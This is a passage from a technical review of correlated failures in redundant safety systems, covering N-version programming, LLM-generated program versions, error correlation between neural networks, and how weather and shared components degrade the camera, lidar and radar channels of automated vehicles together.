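Inputs can also be difficult because of the logic of the task, even when the programmers share no misunderstanding. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition has no effect while another condition is true, since the alarm sounds anyway. It matters only when all the conditions should be false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. If this is true of a fraction P₀ of inputs, and the versions' internal errors are independent,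 the versions fail together about 1/P₀ times as often as the product predicts. With P₀ = 0.01, this gives the factor of 100 in the example above.

Knight and Leveson's task contains many conditions of this kind. Bishop estimates that masking could raise its coincident failures by a factor of 10 to 100, and calls the task "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. The tenfold excess of coincident failures that Knight and Leveson found is therefore a poor guide to the excess in other software. But the versions written for the NASA task also failed together, even though that task allowed little masking.

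### Different methods with different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee draw all versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The methods might differ in programming language or in the type of algorithm, for instance. The probability that a version from A and a version from B both fail is then

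P = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere, but A and B have no such inputs in common. The two versions then never fail together.

This result is sensitive to overlap between the methods' difficult inputs. If one in ten of A's difficult inputs is also difficult for B, the joint failure probability rises to 10⁻⁵, ten times the product of the individual failure probabilities. It falls below that product only if the overlap is less than one in 100.

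Still, mixing methods is a sensible default even when nobody knows the covariance. The formulas imply, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that a mixed pair is on average no worse than the worse of the two unmixed pairs, A with A or B with B. It can be worse than the better unmixed pair if the second method is poor.

Bishop gives an example of negative dependence from programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs never failed together, because one fault produced only wrong 1s and the other only wrong 0s. Mobileye relies on the same mechanism when it argues that fog makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar report objects that aren't there. Other pairs of faults in the reactor programs coincided far more often than independence predicts, mostly because of problems in the requirements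 specification that the teams shared.

### Several versions or one good one

Dependent failures reduce the benefit of extra versions but need not remove it. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average two-out-of-three vote fails 19 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600, but a factor of 19 may still justify the cost of the extra versions.

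*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises Hatton's 1997 argument that three versions of ordinary quality with a voter will be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version that costs the same to develop. Hatton also argued that the advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

Littlewood and colleagues reply that the second claim depends on whether versions become more or less dependent as they improve, and that either can happen. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time. The advantage of voting first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92, which broadly supports Hatton. The NASA data show the opposite trend. Voting reduced failures only by a factor of two under the test conditions in which single versions failed least, but by a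 factor of 64 under conditions in which they failed more than 100 times as often. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed for this question. They conclude that Hatton's advice may be right for a given project, but that nobody can rely on it without measuring the dependence.

Bishop compares one version with three using a simple calculation. Suppose that each version is free of faults with probability p, independently of the others. At least two of three are then fault-free with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this equals 0.5, so three versions are no safer than one. At p = 0.9, using three versions instead of one reduces the risk from 10% to 2.8%, and at p = 0.99 from 1% to 0.03%. By this calculation, diversity helps most when the versions are already good, so it cannot replace careful development. A team that writes only one version could also spend the savings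 on testing it. And if the specification is wrong, a vote among versions that all follow it will be wrong too.

### Programs written by language models

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct software, have made it cheap. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether versions written by language models fail independently.

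Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
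| Failures of the worst version, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This ratio understates how similar their failures were, because the worst program accounts for most of the 115 joint failures expected under independence. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio ranged from 17 to 155.

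Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them.

Using different agent systems helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131.

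*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent. Three versions from the same model achieved 27% of that improvement, and versions from different models achieved 44%. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost none.

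Going from three versions to five did not raise these shares. Programs from the best pairing of models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems by vote, while GPT-OSS, the best single model, solved 98% alone. Most of the twelve models were small or already old by 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current ones. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

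Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller to thousands of programs for three small mathematical tasks. Fourteen language models wrote some of the programs, and people had submitted the others to a contest website before such models existed. In all three tasks, two programs drawn at random from the human-written group, or two from the model-written group, failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

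Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one usually improved reliability more than pairing two of the same kind. In one task, which takes two whole numbers as input, Almeida and colleagues selected programs with an average failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Two human-written programs failed together 168 times less often than one failed alone. The factor was about 3,300 for two model-written programs and 6,300 for a mixed pair. Independent failures would give a factor of 10,000. For some selections of programs in this task, mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts, which Littlewood and Miller's probability model allows.

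Programs written by people and programs written by models tended to fail on different inputs. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 of the tests have a first number larger than the second, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number would always come first.

Mixed pairs had a much smaller advantage in another task. At an average failure probability of 10⁻⁵, they improved on single programs by a factor of 407, about 1/250 of the improvement that independent failures would give. In the task with two numbers, pairing human programs with programs from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave an improvement factor of 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because the human program alone provided almost all of the pair's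 reliability.

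## Why separately trained neural networks make the same errors

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Two teams that train pedestrian detectors separately often use the same public images, labelling conventions and starting weights, and any of these can be a common cause of failure.

### What redundant networks share

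If a training set contains hardly any overturned lorries, every network trained on it has little chance to learn what one looks like. Networks can also learn the same misleading cues from a training set. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) compared networks first trained on everyday photographs with networks first trained on medical scans. After further training on the same medical images, their predictions became more alike, although their internal representations differed. One suggested explanation is that both had learned the same misleading cues.

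Defects in a dataset can also distort the evidence for every channel that uses it. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that 44 of the 50 public test frames in a cooperative driving dataset also appear in the released training or validation data. Two channels developed on that release could both look better than they are.

Networks learn from labels what counts as correct. Suppose that, under the labelling rules, annotators skip pedestrians who are mostly hidden behind parked cars. Networks trained on those labels will learn to ignore such people. If the test images are labelled under the same rules, the test will not count these misses, so the measured failure correlation will be too low. Careless labelling in the test set has the opposite effect, because two networks that are both right will both be marked wrong.

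Most developers start from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own task. If the pretrained network hardly distinguishes a grey trailer from the sky, several detectors built on it may have the same weakness.

A network's architecture, the layout of its layers, limits what it can represent. Two networks that shrink their input to the same low resolution will both lose a small, distant object. Training usually minimizes the average error over all examples. A rare hazard adds little to that average, so two networks can both reach an excellent score and still fail on it.

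### Pairs of small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues tested how much some of these factors matter. They used EMNIST, which has small images of handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR10, which has small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and machines. They trained pairs of networks on either the same images or disjoint halves of the training set. The networks in each pair had the same or different architectures (two or three convolutional layers), and the same or different methods of drawing the random initial weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times. The table shows four of these combinations.

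| Training images | Architecture and initialisation | EMNIST: ρ | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: ρ | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Same | Different | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Disjoint | Same | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| Disjoint | Different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors, but changing the architecture or initialisation made almost no difference. Statistical tests rejected independence for every combination. The separate images were disjoint halves of one collection, with the same sources and labelling rules, so the experiment did not test the effect of gathering or labelling images differently.

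The lower correlation did not produce a better pair, because the networks with disjoint data were also less accurate, although Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network had half of the training data. Putting the accuracies and correlations into the formula for joint failure shows that both networks fail on about 6.5% of EMNIST images, whether or not they shared data. On CIFAR10 the joint failure rate rises from about 22% with shared data to 26% with disjoint data, so a designer who compared only the correlations would choose the worse pair.

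Gottschalk and colleagues then asked whether the dependence disappears among images of similar difficulty. They used entropy as a proxy for difficulty. Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability over many. They added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images by the total into eight equal groups. For networks trained on disjoint data, the correlation fell from close to 1.0 in the most confident group to about 0.25 in the most uncertain, but the tests still rejected independence.

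When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. A fusion rule that discounts uncertain outputs would let these errors through. Some of the errors could come from mislabelled test images, on which any good network would appear confidently wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training networks to fail differently and giving them simulated sensors, but neither method made the networks' errors independent.

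### Why the values may not carry over

These networks were tiny, the images were toy examples, and the error rates of roughly 9% to 34% were far higher than a safety case could accept. A correlation of 0.6 at such error rates does not imply the same correlation at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

Under Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, better training could move the correlation between the networks' failures close to 0 or up to 1. If training divided the failure probability on every input by 1,000, the EMNIST networks trained on disjoint data would each fail on about one in 10,000 images, and their correlation would drop from 0.58 to about 0.0005. They would still fail together six times as often as the product rule predicts. If training instead removed all failures except those on a small set of images that every network gets wrong, the correlation would rise to 1 and adding a second network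 would provide no benefit.

Measuring the correlation directly at low failure rates takes a lot of data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is small enough to justify multiplying the channels' failure probabilities requires about as many test cases as showing the whole system is safe. For two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, that means hundreds of millions of cases, even if the true correlation is zero. Larger experiments can therefore show which design choices make errors more or less alike, but they cannot establish a value of ρ for a safety case.

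### More different training methods

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier work had found that accurate models rarely fail on images that less accurate models get right. Gontijo-Lopes et al. suspected this was because developers had trained nearly all of those models the same way.

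One study compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in more and more respects. Most of the analysis used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. For each pair of models, the study counted the images that only one of them classified correctly. This number was lowest for copies that differed only in their random initial weights. It rose with different training settings, then different architectures, then different objectives, and was highest for models trained on different large datasets. The most dissimilar models tended to differ in both objective and dataset, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of the two.

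The datasets in this last group came from different sources, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues used two halves of one dataset. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature images. Combining ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) with ALIGN (75.5%), a model of the same type as CLIP, gave 83.4% accuracy. If their failures had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on 94% of images. The combination may have fallen short of that because the models shared errors or because the more confident model was sometimes the wrong one.

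Less accurate models can help too. Adding only models below 78% accuracy to one with 82.9% raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%. This is encouraging for designers who want a simple second channel, provided it is trained differently enough from the first.

### Shared pretrained weights

The component sharing hypothesis holds that systems built from shared parts fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with providing evidence for it in 2022. Pretrained weights may be one such part. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes, while networks that start from random weights make different ones.

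In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in networks that outline organs or tumours in medical images. They froze the weights of 11 public pretrained networks and trained small output layers on top, four for each network. They then scored how well each outline matched the correct one and correlated the scores across test cases.

On five tasks, the average correlation was 0.87 to 0.96 for pairs of networks built on the same weights or on two closely related releases, and 0.23 to 0.68 for all other pairs. In a larger comparison of 17 networks, different members of one model family had intermediate values. Some cases are harder for every network, but the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for this, so shared weights seem to add further dependence.

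To express what this costs, Choi and colleagues calculate an effective size for a group of M networks with average failure correlation r:

M ÷ (1 + (M − 1)r).

A group of four networks has an effective size of four if their failures are uncorrelated and one if they always fail together. Groups of four different pretrained networks had average effective sizes between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task. Roughly the worst third of all scores were treated as failures, a much looser criterion than a safety case would use. Effective size describes how much the number of failures varies, not the probability that all four networks fail.

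Fine-tuning can make separately pretrained networks more alike. When the task was outlining the optic cup, a part of the eye, fine-tuning the full networks raised the correlation between them from 0.31 to about 0.6 and reduced the effective size of a group of four from 2.4 to about 1.7. When the task was finding polyps, fine-tuning had little effect. Separate pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that two channels will remain different if both are then trained on the same driving data.

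Choi and colleagues also trained two architectures from scratch. Pairs with the same architecture were more correlated than mixed pairs, by 0.13 on a heart task and 0.32 on the optic cup. Gottschalk and colleagues saw almost no effect of architecture, but their two designs differed by only one layer.

One comparison included MRSegmentator, whose developers made some of its training labels with help from another system, TotalSegmentator. Together, two versions of MRSegmentator and one of TotalSegmentator had an effective size of only 1.07 models on CT scans and 1.27 on MRI scans. The labels may explain only part of this overlap, because the systems also use related architectures.

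### Whether better models make more similar errors

Two accurate models agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure called error consistency in 2020 to correct for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 0.82. If c_obs is 0.91, κ is 0.5. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that κ is a rescaled covariance. For two models with equal accuracy, κ equals the failure correlation ρ.

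Researchers have mostly used error consistency to compare vision models with people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 on images unlike the models' training data, so even a person and a network do not fail independently. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that the confidence intervals in earlier studies were too wide to rank individual models, although people still resembled one another more than models resembled people.

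Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is, and applied it to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that question difficulty does not explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that mistakes are more similar between models from the same company.

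Both studies tested language models, so they cannot settle whether the errors of two camera networks will become more or less similar as the networks improve. They are still a reason to measure the dependence between those errors again after each major upgrade.

Some of these comparisons also depend on the analyst's choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that excess agreement between models can almost vanish under a different definition of independence or with a different selection of models and questions. For example, an analyst could treat agreement on hard questions as expected rather than excess. This matters for claims about why models agree, but a safety argument that multiplies failure probabilities needs the failures to be statistically independent, whatever the reason for the agreement.

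### Detectors for driving

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors on 2,000 camera images from the driving simulator CARLA. One detector, YOLOv8n, made at least one error in 31.1% of the images. In 22.9% of the images, YOLOv8n and four detectors of other designs all made at least one error. Because the detectors could be wrong about different objects in the same image, Nagao and Machida also counted errors object by object. By that count, YOLOv8n was wrong in 19.4% of cases, and all five detectors were wrong in 4.4%, which no voting rule can correct.

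Their results for pairs are enough to roughly calculate the failure correlation. The table is based on the assumption that both detectors in a pair err equally often, and its errors include false alarms as well as misses.

| Pair of detectors | Errors shared by both | Expected if independent | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 4.6% | 0.64 |
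| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |

Of the 21 pairs of detectors that Nagao and Machida tested, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which belong to the same family, have the most correlated errors, and FCOS and SSD have the least. The choice of detectors therefore matters a good deal, but a different name or design is not by itself a reliable sign that two detectors will make different errors. SSD's errors are far more similar to YOLOv8n's than to FCOS's.

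Detectors can also share a type of weakness without failing on the same inputs. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests on street images with artificial objects inserted. Several models missed objects depending more on their position in the image than on what they were, but the positions where objects were missed differed between models. Attackers look for weaknesses that networks do share, because an image designed to fool one network can often fool another.

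Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded on real roads. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. These rates are high partly because a box in the wrong place counts as a miss and many of the objects are far away. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 21.3% of the time. They did so 31.2% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.40.

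Distance explains part of the correlation between the two detectors' misses, since distant objects are hard for both. But the misses are still correlated within each distance band that Cao and colleagues report. The correlation is about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres and about 0.51 for those beyond 50 metres. Within 10 metres, both detectors miss the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent.

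## Different sensors under the same weather, light and road

Two neural networks that process camera images depend on the same light, so a dark or blurred scene makes the task harder for both. A camera, a lidar and a radar receive different signals, and a condition that spoils one signal may leave the others intact. Using different sensors is therefore a better reason to expect separate failures than any difference in training, though how separate the failures are depends on the physics of the sensors.

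### How the three sensors work

A camera collects light that the sun, street lamps or headlights cast on the scene. The light passes through a lens and a colour filter to a chip of light-sensitive pixels, and a processor turns their readings into an image (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). The image has colour and fine detail, but software has to work out distances from geometry. In the dark, the camera gets too little light, and a low sun can saturate the pixels.

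Most lidars measure distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But the light has to cross the air twice, so fog that lets half of it through one way lets only a quarter through on the round trip. Droplets and snowflakes also scatter some light straight back, which can look like an object. Dark, absorbent surfaces return weak echoes.

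Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller and hardly disturb the waves, but raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size, so heavy rain weakens the signal. Radar measures relative speed directly, from the shift in the echo's frequency. Its picture is coarse, and an echo that bounces off a guard rail or tunnel wall can look like a vehicle where there is none.

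The table shows roughly how much each condition degrades each sensor, based mainly on the research that Possenti and colleagues review.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Degrades together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Strongly | Hardly | Hardly | – |
| Low sun, glare | Strongly | Somewhat | Hardly | Camera and lidar |
| Fog | Strongly | Strongly | Hardly | Camera and lidar |
| Heavy rain, spray | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | All three |
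| Heavy snow, sleet | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | All three |
| Water or dirt on the sensor | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | All three |
| Dark clothing or paint | At night | Strongly | Hardly | Camera and lidar, at night |
| Signals from other cars' sensors | Hardly | Somewhat | Somewhat | Lidar and radar |
| Metal clutter, reflecting walls | Hardly | Hardly | Strongly | – |

Many of the sensors' error mechanisms differ. Darkness affects only the camera and metal clutter mainly the radar, so a camera and a radar share fewer weaknesses than a camera and a lidar. But two conditions that each degrade one sensor can occur in the same place. At a tunnel entrance, the light reaching the camera changes suddenly just as the radar starts to receive echoes from the walls.

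Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 kinds of synthetic fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings. Engineers can use it to test how a car behaves when several sensors degrade at once, but not to measure how often that happens on the road. There is comparatively little research on radar faults, so radar's good reputation may partly reflect a lack of tests.

### Sensors that overlap only in part

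The argument for redundancy assumes that each channel can do the job alone. Weast and Mobileye make this claim about a camera subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem. It is plausible for detecting a large obstacle in the lane in good weather, but not for other tasks.

Of cameras, lidars and radars, only cameras can tell whether a traffic light is red. The simulated test car in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses a camera, a lidar and a radar to detect obstacles, but a single telephoto camera to read traffic lights. If that camera fails, the lidar might still detect the pole, but not the colour of the light. A subsystem without cameras has to get the colour from another source.

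Radar gets a distant car's speed from a single measurement, whereas a camera or a pulsed lidar has to compare positions over time. If two positions measured a tenth of a second apart are each off by 10 centimetres, the speed can be off by 2 metres per second. At long range a camera's distance errors are usually much larger than 10 centimetres, so the camera can confirm that a car is there but cannot replace the radar's speed measurement.

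*On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem et al., 2020) introduced the term "incomplete redundancy" for systems in which each sensor contributes part of the information and the parts overlap to an extent that changes with the environment. Established functional safety methods do not cover this case. Whenever they consider redundancy, "it is complete redundancy", according to *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project.

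When two sensors do complementary jobs, multiplying their failure probabilities is wrong even if the failures are independent. If a task needs the camera to recognise an object and the radar to locate it, the task fails when either sensor fails, so its failure probability is roughly the sum of theirs.

Weather can also turn a redundant pair into a single channel. If fog blinds the camera, the car depends on its radar alone until the fog clears. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) therefore grade each sensor separately for every task, operating condition and direction. A car may detect obstacles well overall and still have a weak spot on one side.

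Ferreira and Fallahi combine the grades of overlapping sensors with the formula 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), so two sensors graded 0.9 score 0.99 together. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent sensors works. They warn that their grades are not probabilities and that the rule does not assume independence. An engineer who read 0.99 as a 1% failure rate would be assuming independence without noticing.

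Warg describes a proposal to give each sensor a contract that guarantees a certain performance only under stated environmental conditions and up to a certain ASIL. The project investigated several such methods but found no complete solution for incomplete redundancy.

### Evidence of dependence between sensors

Gottschalk and colleagues limit their claim of strong correlation to simple networks that process the same sensor's data. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues ran on the nuScenes dataset had a failure correlation of about 0.40. That figure pools all the conditions in the dataset, so it does not isolate the effect of weather.

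Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested two sensor fusion networks, L4DR and 3D-LRF, on K-Radar, a driving dataset recorded in many kinds of weather. They sorted its 58 drives by the state of the camera image: clear in 21, partly covered in 28, and completely blocked by snow, rain or fog in nine. They tested each network first with only lidar and radar, then with a camera added. The scores below are average precision for finding cars, from 0 to 100, and both misses and false alarms lower them.

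| Network and sensors | Clear image | Partly covered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added with RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added with RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The lidar and radar networks receive no camera image, yet they performed by far the worst on the drives where the camera was blind. This suggests that all three sensors degrade together in the worst weather. Park and colleagues explain that severe weather often leaves only a few lidar and radar points on an object. Lidar and radar are then more likely to miss the object, as a blocked camera does. Mobileye's 2017 argument for approximate independence relied on the sensors failing differently in such weather, with lidar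 reporting objects that weren't there and the camera missing real ones.

The drives also differed in ways other than weather. L4DR with lidar and radar scored 89.7 in fog, 76.8 in normal weather and 53.8 in heavy snow. The higher score in fog probably reflects easier traffic or roads on those drives. The size of the drop is uncertain because the blocked group has only nine drives. Average precision also cannot be converted into a failure correlation.

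Adding a blocked camera in the ordinary way made both networks worse. RAF, the method Park and colleagues propose, estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the influence of the unreliable parts. With a blocked camera, RAF brought the scores back to about the level of lidar and radar alone, which is the most one could expect.

In the same tests, adding lidar to RobuRCDet, a network that uses a camera and a radar, raised its score in heavy snow from 45.1 to 60.0. Although snow also degrades lidar, the lidar still supplied information that the other two sensors lacked.

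### How much a small correlation matters in a vote

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how correlation affects a majority vote among three identical sensors. It lists strong gusts of rain and objects that reflect little as possible shared causes of error. In its model, each sensor measures 20 times a second and makes a dangerous error once in 10⁷ hours.

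If the errors were independent, the vote would be wrong 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour, or once in about 20,000 times the age of the universe. A correlation of 10⁻⁵ raises the rate by a factor of about seven million, to 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour. The first rate is so low because two rare errors would have to fall within the same twentieth of a second by chance. A gust of rain lasts for many measurements and can affect all three sensors during all of them.

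Berk and colleagues also worked out how long engineers would have to test each sensor to show that the vote is wrong at most once in 10⁷ hours:

- 40 hours if the errors are independent
- up to 5,900 hours if the correlation is at most 10⁻⁴
- 19.2 million hours if the sensors always fail together, the same as for a single sensor

These results come from a model. Berk and colleagues did not measure the correlation between real sensors, and they expect that showing it to be low would probably take a larger, separate test effort.

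Ordinary cars could supply more data, but nobody labels what was really on the road. Berk and others have tried to infer each sensor's reliability by comparing its output with that of the other sensors on the car. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* describes a trial with five sensors whose views overlap, checked against high-resolution lidar and human labels. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) got close to the true reliabilities on Waymo data, but their estimates changed with the method's settings. Such comparisons also help little with joint failures, because an object that every sensor misses causes no disagreement.

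### Failure rates for each kind of weather

For a single sensor, an error rate averaged over all weather is a reasonable summary. Berk and colleagues weight the rate in each kind of weather by how common that weather is. Their example region has 65% sun, 15% cloud, 15% rain and 5% snow, and they divide the test hours in the same proportions. The result applies only to regions with a similar climate.

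The average hides the conditions that matter most for a pair of channels. Suppose two channels in the same climate miss hazards at the rates below, independently of each other within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Share of encounters | Each channel misses | Both miss | Share × both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun or cloud | 80% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Rain | 15% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
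| Snow | 5% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

On average, each channel misses 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ of hazards. Squaring this gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which would meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the stopped-vehicle example. The true joint rate is the sum of the last column, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the target and comes almost entirely from snow.

Rates for each condition also show where to test. In the braking example, about 1,400 encounters without a miss were enough for each channel. If these encounters follow the climate above, only 70 of them are in snow. By the same statistical rule, 70 without a miss support a miss probability of about 1 in 72. Snow's contribution to the joint rate could then be as high as 10⁻⁵, 20 times the target. Bringing it down to the target takes at least 315 encounters in snow, which is still manageable on a test track.

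Werling and colleagues recommend this kind of split when engineers can identify a common cause. They stage rare situations on a test track and choose when and where to test to get the weather they need.

This correction is only partial, because conditions also vary within each category. Suppose all the misses in snow occur in the heaviest fifth of it, where each channel misses 5% of hazards. Each channel still misses 1% of hazards in snow overall, but both miss together five times as often as the table indicates. Engineers can split the category again, but each part then has less data.

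Conditions can also interact. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements of how far away a sensor detects a vehicle. Changing one factor at a time over 100 runs did not reveal that the vehicle's orientation mattered, but 96 runs covering every combination of four factors did, and they showed that the effect depended on the car's own speed.

### Narrowing the operational design domain

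If the car in the example does not drive itself in snow, each channel's average miss rate falls by a factor of about 22. The joint rate falls by a factor of about 3,000, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, because snow caused almost all the joint misses. The joint rate is then about three times the product of the two averages, compared with 18 times before. A narrower ODD therefore reduces the dependence between the channels as well as their individual failure rates.

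A speed limit can help in a similar way by shortening the stopping distance. BMW's system drives at up to 60 km/h. At the braking rate in Werling and colleagues' example, a car stops from that speed in about 20 metres, compared with about 93 metres from 130 km/h. A slower car can therefore rely on detecting objects at closer range, where Cao and colleagues found both fewer misses and a lower correlation between camera and lidar.

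Johansson, Alissa and colleagues suggest that the car make this adjustment while driving. The sensors have to determine their own current capability, and the car slows down or keeps a larger distance when that capability drops.

Both measures require the car to detect in time that conditions have changed. In one of the ESPLANADE project's examples, an automated truck that is about to leave its ODD prompts the driver to take over and stops in its lane if the driver does not respond. But snow can start within minutes, and the car may have to detect it with the same sensors the snow is degrading.

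## Shared parts upstream of redundant channels

Redundant channels can also depend on the same parts inside the car. In the braking example, the camera and radar channels may share a power supply and a clock, and their developers worked from the same requirement.

The table lists eight things the two channels might share upstream. Engineers often detect a faulty channel by comparing it with the others, which works only if the fault makes the channels' outputs differ or stop.

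| Shared part | Possible failure | Effect on both channels | Do they still agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Voltage drops out | Both go silent | No output to compare |
| Computer | Processor halts | Both go silent | No output to compare |
| Clock | Time stamps are late | Both report old distances as current | Yes |
| Calibration target | Target is misaligned | Both place objects too far to one side | Yes |
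| Vehicle position | Estimate is 2 metres off | Both assign a stopped vehicle to the wrong lane | Yes |
| Map | Lane layout is out of date | Both check the wrong strip of road | Yes |
| Software library | A function returns a wrong value or crashes | Both make the same error or stop | Yes, if they keep running |
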